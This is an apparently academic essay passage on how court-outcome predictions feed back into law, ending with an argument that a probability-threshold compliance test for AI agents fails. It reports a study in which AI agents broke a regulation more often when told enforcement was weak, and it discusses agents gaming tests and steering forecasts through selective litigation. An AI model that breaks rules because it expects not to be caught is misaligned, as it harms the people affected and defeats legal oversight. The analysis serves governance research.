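A mistaken prediction can also affect a whole field of law. In *Berrier v. Simplicity Manufacturing*, a 2009 case about a child injured by a riding lawn mower, the Third Circuit predicted that the Pennsylvania Supreme Court would replace its old test for defective products with a newer one. Two years later the Third Circuit told its trial judges to keep using the new test, while Pennsylvania's own courts went on applying the old one. Two people hurt by the same product could face different law depending on whether their cases were in federal or state court. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to adopt the newer test.

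Predictions can also spread between courts. *Intercircuit Deference in Diversity Cases* describes how federal appeals courts follow one another's decisions unless they think them wrong, and how a court can gain a reputation as an expert in a field. In 1980 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, predicted that Elvis Presley's right to control the commercial use of his name and image had ended with his death. The next year, the Second Circuit adopted that prediction instead of making its own, out of deference to judges who knew Tennessee better. In 1987 a Tennessee appeals court decided that the right had survived him.

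American courts can send hundreds or thousands of similar claims to one federal judge. Trial Magazine notes that the judge's prediction of state law can then affect the rights of all those claimants.

The main remedy is certification. The federal court sends the legal question and the relevant facts to the state's highest court, which can answer or decline. If it answers, the federal court applies the answer to the case, and lawyers throughout the state have an authoritative ruling. Florida authorised the procedure in 1945, and nearly every state now has it.

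Certification takes time, and the state court may refuse. In the lawn mower case, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to answer the Third Circuit's question, and the Third Circuit then made its own prediction. The procedure also depends on federal judges recognising their uncertainty, since judges who feel sure of a wrong answer have no reason to ask.

Sloviter's list doesn't give an error rate. Calculating one would require a count of all the predictions, including those that no state court reviewed. If people bring doubtful predictions back to court more often, the error rate among reviewed predictions will be higher than the rate among all predictions.

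### Rights that no court has clearly established

Americans can sue for money when officials violate their constitutional rights. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, an official does not have to pay unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, a plaintiff often needs an earlier ruling from the Supreme Court or the local federal appeals court that found very similar conduct unconstitutional.

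A court can therefore ask whether the official violated the Constitution and whether earlier rulings had made that clear. In 2001 the Supreme Court required judges to answer the constitutional question first, but it unanimously dropped that requirement in *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009). If no earlier ruling clearly establishes the right, judges can now dismiss the claim for damages without deciding whether the right exists.

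When a court skips the constitutional question, the next plaintiff can be left in the same position. For example, in 2014 Levi Frasier recorded Denver police officers using force during an arrest, and he later sued because officers had pressed him to hand over the video. In 2021 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado, granted the officers immunity. The officers had learned in training that people may record the police, but the court held that only court rulings can clearly establish a right. It declined to decide whether the Constitution protected Frasier's recording, so a later plaintiff couldn't cite the case as a ruling that recording was protected.

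There is a respectable argument for skipping the constitutional question. *A Qualified Defense of Qualified Immunity* (Nielson and Walker, 2018) notes that courts traditionally avoid constitutional questions they don't need to answer, though it recognises the risk of "constitutional stagnation". A judge may also be reluctant to make new law when the lawyers have argued the point badly and the answer won't change who wins.

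Nielson and Walker (2015), in *The New Qualified Immunity*, studied how judges used this discretion in more than 800 appeals court decisions made after *Pearson*. Courts still decided the constitutional question most of the time, but some appeals courts skipped it more often than others, and courts may have been avoiding certain kinds of question. Nielson and Walker also suggest that judges' political views may affect which questions they answer, and therefore how fast the law develops and in what direction.

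The most important figure for feedback is how often courts grant immunity but also find that the official violated the Constitution, because a grant of immunity helps later plaintiffs only when it includes that finding. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Nielson and Walker found 43 such opinions among the 844 in their data, or about one in twenty. The data covered three years and 1,460 claims. A contributor to the blog read all 43 opinions and found little constitutional innovation in them. The contributor also cites research showing that courts much more often grant immunity without ruling on the constitutional claim.

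A larger study, *Unaccountable* (Tiezzi, McNamara and Pohl, 2024), used algorithms to classify federal appeals from 2010 to 2020 and found 5,526 that raised qualified immunity. Officials alone won 59% of them and plaintiffs alone won 24%. The study comes from the Institute for Justice, which represents plaintiffs in these cases and wants courts or Congress to abolish the doctrine. The 59% includes appeals in which the official had done nothing unconstitutional, so it doesn't measure how often judges skipped the constitutional question.

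Tiezzi and colleagues note that unpublished opinions leave another gap in the record, because only published ones count as clearly established law. Appeals courts differ in how many opinions they publish. If judges answered the constitutional question in half of the relevant cases and published half of those answers, it would take four cases on average to get a usable answer to a new question.

Several things can break the cycle. The Supreme Court allows liability without a matching precedent when the violation is obvious, but it used this exception in only two of the 24 immunity cases it heard between 2002 and 2020. The immunity defence doesn't apply when a plaintiff asks for an order to stop a practice instead of damages. Judges rarely explain why they decide or skip the constitutional question, and Nielson and Walker propose requiring them to.

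Other courts can also supply the missing rulings. In 2022 the Tenth Circuit considered the case of a man obstructed by an officer while filming a traffic stop in 2019. This time it held that the right to film the police was clearly established, relying on general free-speech principles and on rulings by six other appeals courts. If all of those courts had skipped the question too, the Tenth Circuit would have had much less to rely on.

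### Tax positions and the odds of success

Some US tax penalties depend on how well the law supported what the taxpayer claimed. Suppose a company owner claims a deduction that saves her $50,000 in tax, and a court later disallows it. She has to pay the $50,000 with interest. If the shortfall is large enough compared with her correct tax bill, she also owes a 20% penalty, or $10,000, but she can avoid the penalty if her position had enough legal support.

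*Substantial understatement of income tax* (eCFR) ranks the standards of support for a tax position. A position meets the "more likely than not" standard if it has a better than 50% chance of being upheld. "Substantial authority" is a lower standard, which requires the statutes, regulations, rulings and other official sources in favour of the position to be substantial compared with those against it. "Reasonable basis" is lower still, but a merely arguable position does not meet it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

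| Standard | Approximate chance of success | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Required, with other conditions, for transactions that taxpayers must report as potentially abusive |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | Avoids the ordinary penalty without special disclosure |
| Reasonable basis | About 20% | Avoids the ordinary penalty if the taxpayer discloses the position |

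Only the 50% comes from the regulation. The 20% is a practitioners' figure from the Federal Bar Association's *Reliance on Authorities Penalties and Penalty Defenses* (2022), which also describes an intermediate standard of about one in three. Tax advisers commonly use 40% for substantial authority. These are conventions, not measured success rates. The rates would be difficult to measure because courts rule only on positions that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) notices and the two sides don't settle.

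A taxpayer can't count the chance of avoiding an audit when she judges whether a claim has substantial authority or a reasonable basis. The regulation excludes that chance because it would make almost any claim look "more likely than not" to succeed. If the IRS audits 1% of returns like hers and a deduction has a 10% chance of surviving in court, she'll keep the money 99.1% of the time. For transactions that taxpayers must report, Section 6664 of the tax code also excludes the chance of a settlement, so her belief that the claim would succeed must rest on the merits alone.

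Bad claims can still be profitable under this exclusion. With the same odds, claiming the deduction saves her $50,000, and her expected loss is $540 including the penalty. The exclusion only stops her from treating weak enforcement as evidence that the claim is lawful.

Taxpayers can also undermine the standards by consulting several advisers, even if all of them are honest. Suppose a position has a 35% chance, and honest advisers' estimates typically vary by ten points either way. One adviser has about a 7% chance of putting it above 50%. If the taxpayer asks ten independent advisers and keeps the most favourable opinion, the chance that it exceeds 50% rises to about half. Some advisers have also been dishonest. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted wrongdoing over tax shelters that it had supported with fraudulent opinion letters and that had produced at least $11 billion in false losses.

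Congress had tightened the rules for reportable transactions the year before. A taxpayer can't establish a reasonable belief with an opinion that rests on unreasonable assumptions, or one from an adviser who helped promote the transaction or whose fee depends on the tax saving. Under the statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, the taxpayer needs substantial authority and proper disclosure as well as a reasonable belief.

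Two further features limit feedback. An adviser's conclusion never counts as authority, though the cases and statutes behind it may. Any number of favourable letters therefore adds no legal support for the next one. The regulation also allows a well-reasoned reading of the statute to provide substantial authority on its own, so a new position doesn't fail just because no court has considered it.

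Second, disclosure helps produce the missing rulings. A taxpayer with only a reasonable basis can avoid the penalty by disclosing her position to the IRS, which gives the agency a chance to challenge it. The IRS can also publish its own view without waiting for a case. Undisclosed positions are harder to correct because they can remain common for years without a ruling.

### When cautious practice becomes the law

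Besides past rulings, courts look at what people normally do, and people often choose what to do by guessing how a court would rule.

In copyright law, for example, "fair use" lets people use some protected work without permission, but the boundary is hard to predict. Suppose a film-maker wants to show a poster in the background of a scene. She thinks there is a 90% chance that this is fair use, a licence costs $1,000, and losing a lawsuit would cost her $100,000. Her expected loss without a licence is $10,000, so she buys the licence even though she probably doesn't need it.

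*Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (Gibson, 2007) explains how these payments can change the law. Courts deciding whether a use is fair consider whether it harms the market for the work. If film-makers usually pay to show posters, a court can treat the fee lost when one doesn't pay as harm, so the use looks less fair than before. Slightly safer uses then become risky, and cautious people license those too.

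In 1994, the Second Circuit applied this reasoning in a case about scientists at the oil company Texaco who had photocopied articles from academic journals. It held that the copying was not fair use, partly because publishers had set up a system through which companies could buy permission. A dissenting judge objected that the argument was circular, since the publishers were entitled to the fees only if the copying wasn't fair use.

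Gibson's companion piece, *Accidental Rights*, extends the argument to trademarks. If television producers routinely blur logos or pay to show them, viewers may come to assume that any visible logo appears with the owner's consent. A producer who shows one without permission may then confuse viewers about whether the owner agreed, which can make the producer liable.

Gibson argues that the feedback comes from settled doctrine and sensible caution, so rights can expand without anyone lobbying for them or ruling badly. He thinks many possible fixes would create more problems than they solved, and he favours small changes in how courts use information about licensing. He explains how rights could expand but doesn't measure how far they have. *Rights Accretion Redux* (2019) revisits the thesis, covering later developments and some things he thought he had got wrong.

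Courts have sometimes declined to treat a willingness to pay for a licence as proof that one was needed. In 2006 the Second Circuit allowed a publisher to reproduce Grateful Dead concert posters at a small size in a history of the band, even though the publisher had tried and failed to agree a licence fee. People who risk a lawsuit can also expand what the law allows without permission, a possibility suggested by the title of Asay (2019), *Risk Taking and Rights Balancing in Intellectual Property Law*. Google scanned more than 20 million books, many without permission, and won a ruling in 2015 that its search service was fair use, but few film-makers could afford a lawsuit of that size.

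A similar process in employment law favours the people who design the practice. After Congress banned job discrimination in 1964, employers adopted grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations to show that they were complying, though the discrimination statutes didn't explicitly require these measures. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found in *When organizations rule* that judges increasingly treated the mere existence of such measures as evidence that an employer hadn't discriminated.

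In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) analysed 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if she relied on a measure without properly examining whether it worked. In trial courts, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In appeals courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

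An employer's harassment policy might not have to achieve much to satisfy a court. In a 2000 case, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. Under her employer's policy, she was supposed to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing. The policy also didn't protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these problems but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

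Employees also did worse when judges deferred. In the 2015 study's statistical model, each employer measure that a judge accepted without scrutiny reduced the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds, which would turn an even chance into about 25%. A measure that the judge had examined and found adequate would have reduced an even chance to about 23%, so the employer benefited almost as much when the judge accepted a measure without examining it.

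The opinions can't show that deference caused the losses. A judge might decide for the employer first and then mention the grievance procedure to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who were otherwise more favourable to employees, and it also appeared when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge. They add that, either way, employers read opinions in which companies with weak policies won, and so have less reason to adopt better ones.

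The study probably misses part of the effect. Lawyers may discourage an employee from suing if she never used the company's grievance procedure, and then no judge considers whether the procedure worked. The study proposes that judges check how a policy operates before drawing any conclusion from its existence.

### What changes when everyone uses the same software

In all four areas, people act on what they think a court will do, and the results become part of the record that later courts or litigants consult. Gaps in that record have similar effects. When judges skip a constitutional question or a film-maker buys a licence, no court decides what the law permits. Usually someone corrects the pattern by examining the underlying question instead of adding to the pattern, as New York's highest court did in the Guggenheim case.

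People who predict separately also tend to make different mistakes, but they lose this protection against shared error when they all rely on the same software. Human institutions can lose it too, as the Elvis Presley case shows, but the Second Circuit's opinion in that case disclosed whose prediction the court was following. A settlement based on a software forecast usually leaves no such record.

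The IRS doesn't have to accept an opinion letter that a taxpayer bought, and can argue the opposite in court. But in the cyclist's case, both sides might rely on the same forecast and have no disagreement to bring to a judge. Tax law also doesn't count advisers' predictions as authority for later ones, whereas developers may train litigation software on settlements that its own forecasts helped to set. This feedback would also matter for an AI agent that used predicted rulings to decide what it may do.

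Federal courts in Pennsylvania spent five years under a mistaken prediction about defective products, and DeWeerth never got her painting back. One advantage of shared software is that a developer could update every user's forecast within days of a state court ruling. The update could prevent later mistakes, but it would have to wait until someone took the question to court.

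## Why the feedback weakens a compliance test for AI agents

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, such as buying supplies, billing customers or agreeing contracts. Many of these acts have legal consequences, so an agent's designer needs a way to keep it within the law. A court-outcome predictor offers a simple one. The agent may perform an act $a$ only if

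$$\hat{p}(a) < 0.10$$

where $\hat{p}(a)$ is the predicted probability that a court would hold the act unlawful. The 10% limit is only an example, and a designer could choose 1% for acts that might injure someone. Whatever the limit, the test allows some unlawful acts even if the forecasts are perfect. If an agent performs a million acts that each have a 5% chance of being unlawful, courts would condemn about 50,000 of them.

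The probability has to be conditional on a court deciding the case. If it included the chance that nobody sues, almost any small wrong would pass the test, which is why American tax rules require taxpayers to ignore their chance of escaping an audit.

AI agents can become less likely to obey a rule when they learn that it is weakly enforced. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models choose a supplier for a simulated company. A state regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten models obeyed every time. When the instructions added a $2,400 fine and said that auditors were unlikely to catch a violation, seven models obeyed less often. Gemini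 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. A predictor that factored the risk of enforcement into its forecasts could have a similar effect.

### What researchers have proposed

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should build agents that refuse illegal orders and don't use illegal means, especially agents that work for governments. Such an agent has to judge whether an act is likely to break the law, and they list how it should do so as an open research question. It could rely on its own reading of statutes and cases, but it might then reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. They find it "more intuitively appealing" for the agent to follow its prediction of how a court would decide, because courts have the authority to settle what the law means.

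They set no probability limit when they discuss this option, and they point out that some laws binding the executive branch will probably never come before a court. They also say the agent mustn't count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence, lying to the court or obtaining a pardon, since none of these would make the act lawful. They compare this to an Erie guess, a federal judge's prediction of state law, which shouldn't be based on the knowledge that a state judge takes bribes.

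More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) calls predicting judgments a crucial task for these agents but "not the whole picture", because the legal system also depends on reasons. It adds that published opinions are imperfect data, since judges often deliberately leave out part of their reasoning.

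Other proposals give prediction a smaller role. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest that agents could use accepted methods of legal reasoning or, like Hart's judge, treat the law as a standard to follow instead of only avoiding penalties. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, thinks treating the law as a standard has highly desirable properties but doubts that researchers know how to build an agent that does so. Success would also be hard to measure, because agents often find ways to score well on a test without doing what it is meant to measure. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges and their training data to precedent. According to Caputo, when precedents support several answers equally well, a judge chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle. A forecast from past rulings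 is least helpful in those cases.

None of these discussions endorses a fixed limit such as 10%, but one would have practical advantages. It would give an auditor a number to check and spare a company the cost of asking a lawyer about every act. O'Keefe and colleagues think that asking a lawyer each time would make agents much less efficient.

### Two acts that never reach a court

Suppose an agent handles cancellations for a chain of gyms. When a member leaves, it charges $50 for one more month, relying on an unclear clause in the contract. The predictor gives the charge an 8% chance of being unlawful, because courts have held four of 50 similar charges unlawful. But the contracts in those cases were much clearer. If judges who had seen no forecast ruled on a random sample of the agent's charges, they would hold 40% of them unlawful.

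The agent makes the charge because the 8% forecast is below the limit. Nobody sues, because a lawsuit over $50 isn't worth the time. If agents make the charge a million times a year, they collect $50 million, about $20 million of it unlawfully. Retraining leaves the forecast at 8% because there are no new rulings. A careless developer who recorded every unchallenged charge as lawful would lower the forecast further, to about four in a million.

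Another agent, which helps people repair household appliances, could quote a few lines from the manufacturer's manual (act B). The predictor gives this a 15% chance of being unlawful, because courts ruled against the defendants in three of 20 older cases, all about people who had copied whole manuals. Judges would find only 2% of the short quotations unlawful. But 15% is above the limit, so the agent doesn't quote the manual, no manufacturer sues, and no court gets the chance to rule that such quotation is lawful.

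When only lawyers use the predictor, retraining corrects its overestimates of a claimant's chances. The compliance test removes that correction, because agents avoid the act and nobody has anything to sue over. If the predictor underestimates the claimant's chances, as with the gym charge, the same forecast permits the act and discourages lawyers from challenging it. With a 40% fee and $10,000 in costs, as in the cyclist's case, a lawyer would find a claim with an 8% chance of success worth bringing only if it were for more than $312,500. Errors in both directions can therefore last, except where the harm is large.

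A lack of court challenges is evidence that an act is lawful only if people would have gone to court over an unlawful one. Suppose a million charges to customers have gone unchallenged, and all of them raise the same legal question, with a 40% chance that the answer is "unlawful". If one customer in ten million would take an unlawful charge all the way to judgment, there would still be no judgment about 90% of the time, so the absence of one should lower the 40% only to about 38%. If an act instead cost each victim $500,000 and half the victims would go to judgment if it were unlawful, the absence of a judgment among just ten victims would lower the 40% to below 0.1%.

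### The argument and the objections to it

The case against the test has four steps:

1. The test is sound only if its forecasts track counterfactual rulings, the ones courts would give if nobody had a forecast.
2. When agents, litigants and judges use predictors, they change which acts reach court and how judges rule on them.
3. Developers use the changed record to retrain the predictor and to check its accuracy.
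4. Agreement between the forecasts and the record therefore stops being good evidence that an act is lawful.

The test needs counterfactual rulings because judges who follow a forecast can make it come true. A defender of the test can reply that judges are independent, so their actual and counterfactual rulings are the same. That may be largely true. Scores that predict reoffending have had modest effects on American judges, and Hart's argument gives judges a good reason not to follow a prediction of their own decisions. But judges can be independent only in the cases they hear, which don't include those of the gym members.

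A court's ruling is authoritative for the parties to the case, at least until an appeal, even if a forecast influenced it. But an AI agent has to act before there is a ruling, and courts will never rule on most of its acts. The authority of rulings therefore doesn't show that an agent has done all the law requires when it correctly predicts how a court would rule.

Predictors could change which disputes reach court, but a handful of agents wouldn't noticeably change a court's averages. Agents cause few disputes at present, and Kolt notes that they can't sue in their own name because the law doesn't recognise them as persons. For acts like the gym charge, however, the forecast stays wrong because there are so few disputes. If agents are also almost the only ones performing a new kind of act, their choices determine whether courts ever hear about it. Kolt expects agents to use the courts more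 in future, and points out that they could already hire people to help them.

A developer could stop the predictor from learning from cases it has influenced by freezing it, for example by training it only on rulings from before 2023. The frozen version would also be useful for comparison with later versions. But it would miss every later change in the law, and freezing wouldn't correct its original mistakes. It would still give the 8% forecast, which came from old cases about clearer contracts.

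Freezing the forecast also doesn't protect the checks. If a few gym members did sue and judges gave the forecast half the weight in their decisions, the judges would hold 24% of the charges unlawful instead of 40%. An auditor would find the forecast 16 points too low, when it was 32 points below the rate judges would have reached without it. Once a retrained forecast becomes stable, in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, even detailed calibration checks can miss its influence.

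Feedback can greatly reduce how much confidence an auditor should gain when a forecast agrees with later rulings. Suppose the auditor initially gives a forecast a 50% chance of being right and assumes that a right forecast always agrees with later rulings. If a wrong forecast would agree 30% of the time, agreement should raise the auditor's confidence that the forecast is right to 77%. If feedback makes wrong forecasts agree 95% of the time, agreement should raise it only to 51%.

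The best objection to the conclusion is that courts aren't the only source of evidence about the law. A statute may plainly forbid the gym's charge. A consumer protection agency could sue over the $20 million, even though no member would sue over $50. Some evaluations of agents already use a standard that doesn't depend on predicted rulings. For example, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents built on eleven language models by having them choose pictures for web pages, merchandise and presentations from 100 public-domain photographs and 100 copyrighted ones. Each picture's legal status was fixed in advance, so the agents' choices couldn't change the standard.

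This objection is largely right, and it limits the conclusion. Where a statute is clear or a regulator is active, a designer can discover that a forecast is wrong without waiting for a lawsuit. But the 10% test doesn't require anyone to check, and regulators with small budgets may use the same forecasts to choose their cases. Fixed labels also work best when the answer is clear. Hui and colleagues left out situations in which an agent could plausibly claim fair use, and people want forecasts for uncertain cases like these.

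Hui and colleagues and Okamoto and colleagues both studied agents in simulated workplaces, and neither group tested agents that used a court-outcome predictor. Their studies show that agents sometimes break clear rules, but they are not field evidence about the 10% test or its remedies, and they can't show how often acts like A and B would occur. The case against the test rests on reasoning and on what happens when people rely on past or predicted rulings, as with qualified immunity and copyright licences. It is strongest for small harms and new kinds of act, and weakest for large harms, where people have enough at stake to sue despite a low forecast.

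### One forecast for every agent

The gym chain's mistake would matter less if other companies' agents made different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 companies each have their own predictor, and the estimates for the $50 charge average 20% and typically vary by ten points either way. About 160 companies would get an estimate below 10% and make the charge. The other 840 wouldn't, so customers, journalists and regulators could see that most of the industry operates without the charge.

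If all 1,000 companies use the predictor that gives 8%, they all make the charge. The charge then looks like normal business practice, which can sway a court, as it has with copyright licences. Their agreement would add no evidence, because it all comes from one forecast.

Buying predictors from different companies may not solve the problem. Kolt expects most agents to run on a few underlying models, because the leading ones perform much better than the rest. He warns that when such agents write and interpret the law, the result could be a "legal monoculture", with the same quirks and biases appearing in many places at once. Agents that only try to obey the law would share those quirks and biases too. Predictors from two companies could misread the gym's contract in the same way if they use the same model.

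Sharing also magnifies the effect of each new ruling. Courts condemned four of the 50 older charges, so two more adverse rulings would raise the forecast to 11.5% and stop every agent from making the charge. That would be a good result here, but two mistaken rulings would have the same effect. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law. They suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law governing these agents.

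### Agents that choose their lawsuits

This can happen without anyone planning it. The gym's agent makes a charge that its software permits, and the members sensibly decide not to sue over $50. A company or agent that deliberately uses lawsuits to change the forecast poses a different problem.

For example, suppose courts condemned a certain fee in three of 20 past cases, so the forecast is 15% and agents may not charge it. A company has its human staff charge the fee instead. It quickly settles with any customer who has a strong claim and takes only the weakest claims to court. After it wins eleven cases, courts have condemned the fee in three of 31, and the forecast falls to 9.7%. Every agent that uses the software may now charge the fee, even if judges would condemn it in 40% of a random sample of disputes.

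Kolt warns that agents with influence over the rules that apply to them could in effect write their own law. The restrictions that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would stop an agent from relying on bribery or perjury, but choosing which claims to settle is usually legal. A designer could forbid an agent from considering how a lawsuit would affect future forecasts, and an auditor could check whether a company's settled claims were much stronger than the ones it fought. These measures are worth taking, but they wouldn't change what happens with the gym charge or the repair manual.

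### What could repair the test

The remedies address different failures, and several would do nothing for acts that never reach a court.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Act A (forecast too low) | Act B (forecast too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold some forecasts from judges | Judges follow forecasts | No effect without lawsuits | No effect while agents avoid it |
| Exclude influenced cases | The predictor learns from its own effects | Forecast stays at 8% | Forecast stays at 15% |
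| Require enough relevant rulings | Too little case law | Stops the act | Still blocks the act |
| Check statutes and reasons | Gaps and mistakes in the record | Could stop the act | Could justify an exception |
| Bring test cases | Missing outcomes | Corrects the forecast | Corrects it if someone may act first |
| Ask independent lawyers | Errors that all agents share | Could stop the act | Could justify an exception |

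Research on AI systems that only answer questions, which researchers call oracles, offers a way to forecast counterfactual rulings. An oracle that earns a reward for accuracy may learn to give answers that make themselves true. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding the answer from everyone on a few randomly chosen occasions and rewarding the oracle only then. An automated system compares the hidden answer with what happens. The reward is

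$$R' = I_E R$$

where $R$ is the usual reward for accuracy and $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it. The oracle earns most by predicting what happens when nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that it then has no incentive to influence the actual world, because events there don't affect its reward.

A court could hide the forecasts for a random 5% of motions from judges and score the predictor only on those. In the earlier example where judges followed a green label, forecasts of 30% and 70% were both stable. Judges would grant half of the hidden-forecast motions unaided, so a forecast of 50% would score best. But the method needs a ruling to compare with each forecast, and there is no ruling on the gym charge. Litigants may also have their own software, so they could still see a forecast that was hidden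 from the judge.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that hides the answers only inside the system's planning model, so people can always see the real ones. A court could then avoid sealing anything. But the predictor would still need evidence of how judges rule without forecasts, and the best evidence comes from the sealed cases.

Developers can instead change how they score forecasts that people do see. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that scoring rules that normally reward honesty can reward a forecaster for manipulating events. It also presents a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) also studies how to reward honest forecasts when the forecasts can change the outcome.

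A calculation shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In the earlier example where judges would grant 75% of motions unaided and gave the forecast a weight of 0.2, squared error favoured a forecast of about 83%. Suppose the developer instead gives a forecast $p$ a score of

$$e^{kp}\,(1+k(1-p)) \quad\text{or}\quad e^{kp}\,(1-kp)$$

using the left-hand formula if the judge grants the motion and the right-hand one if not. With $k=20$, the best-scoring forecast is about 76%, so most of the exaggeration disappears. The drawback is that the scores become enormous when $p$ is high, so a few confident forecasts dominate the total.

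Even an honest forecast of this kind predicts how judges will rule after seeing it. With the green label, 30% and 70% are both honest forecasts because either one comes true once judges see it. Better scoring rules can stop a predictor from exaggerating, but an agent checking whether an act is lawful needs a prediction of how judges would rule without seeing the forecast.

Excluding influenced cases from retraining is difficult because court files rarely show who consulted a forecast. The developer may have to drop every case after a certain date, which amounts to freezing the predictor. Even if a court recorded who consulted forecasts, the remaining cases might be unusual. For example, if judges consult the software only for routine motions, excluding the influenced cases removes most of the routine ones.

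Requiring a minimum amount of case law is easier to put into practice. If the real rate of adverse rulings were 10%, 29 rulings in a row would all be favourable less than 5% of the time. A designer could therefore require at least 29 relevant rulings, all favourable, before an agent relies on the forecast, or a larger number if some are adverse.

The difficult part is deciding which rulings are relevant. With four adverse rulings in 50, a standard calculation gives a plausible range of 3% to 19%, which excludes the true figure of 40%. The range accounts for chance but not for the difference between clear and unclear contracts. If the designer counted only rulings on unclear clauses, there would be none to count, and the agent would have to stop. The rule would also block many harmless new acts, such as quoting the repair manual.

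An agent could also check its forecast against the statute and give reasons that a person can examine. Lawfare describes argument graphs, which break a legal argument into steps and show how each supports the conclusion. With such a graph, a reviewer could see that the case for the gym's charge depends on rulings about differently worded contracts. But O'Keefe and colleagues' warning about unorthodox conclusions applies to these reasons too, so it would be safer to use them to stop an act than to permit one. If the agent found a strong argument from the copyright statute about the repair manual, it could refer the question to a lawyer. The check is weaker if one model produces both the forecast and the reasons, because it may make the same mistake in both.

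Test cases would supply the rulings that the predictor lacks. Suppose a regulator or the gym chain paid for 20 randomly chosen members to take their claims to judgment. If the true rate were 40%, courts would hold at least five of the charges unlawful about 95% of the time. If it were 8%, that would happen less than 2% of the time. At $10,000 a case, the test would cost $200,000, which is small compared with the $50 million the charge brings in each year. A company that profits from the charge has little reason to pay for the test, so a regulator would probably have to require it. The courts would also have to rule without seeing the forecast.

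The repair manual example is harder, since somebody has to quote the manual before anyone can sue, and American federal courts don't answer hypothetical questions. To get a ruling, the designer would have to let a few supervised agents break the 10% rule. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for this, because they think legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Even 29 test cases might not settle the matter. If the true rate of unfavourable rulings were 2%, there would be only a 56% chance that all 29 rulings were favourable.

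Independent legal review is the most direct way to address shared error, provided that the lawyers form their opinion before they see the forecast and don't consult a chatbot built on the same model. A lesson from the tax shelter cases is that their fee also shouldn't depend on the company's approval. Reviewing every act would cost too much, but the gym's agent makes the same decision a million times, so a $5,000 opinion on the practice would cost half a cent per charge. A designer could require an opinion whenever the number of acts multiplied by the harm from each exceeds a set amount, so that lawyers review small harms before they add up to millions of dollars.
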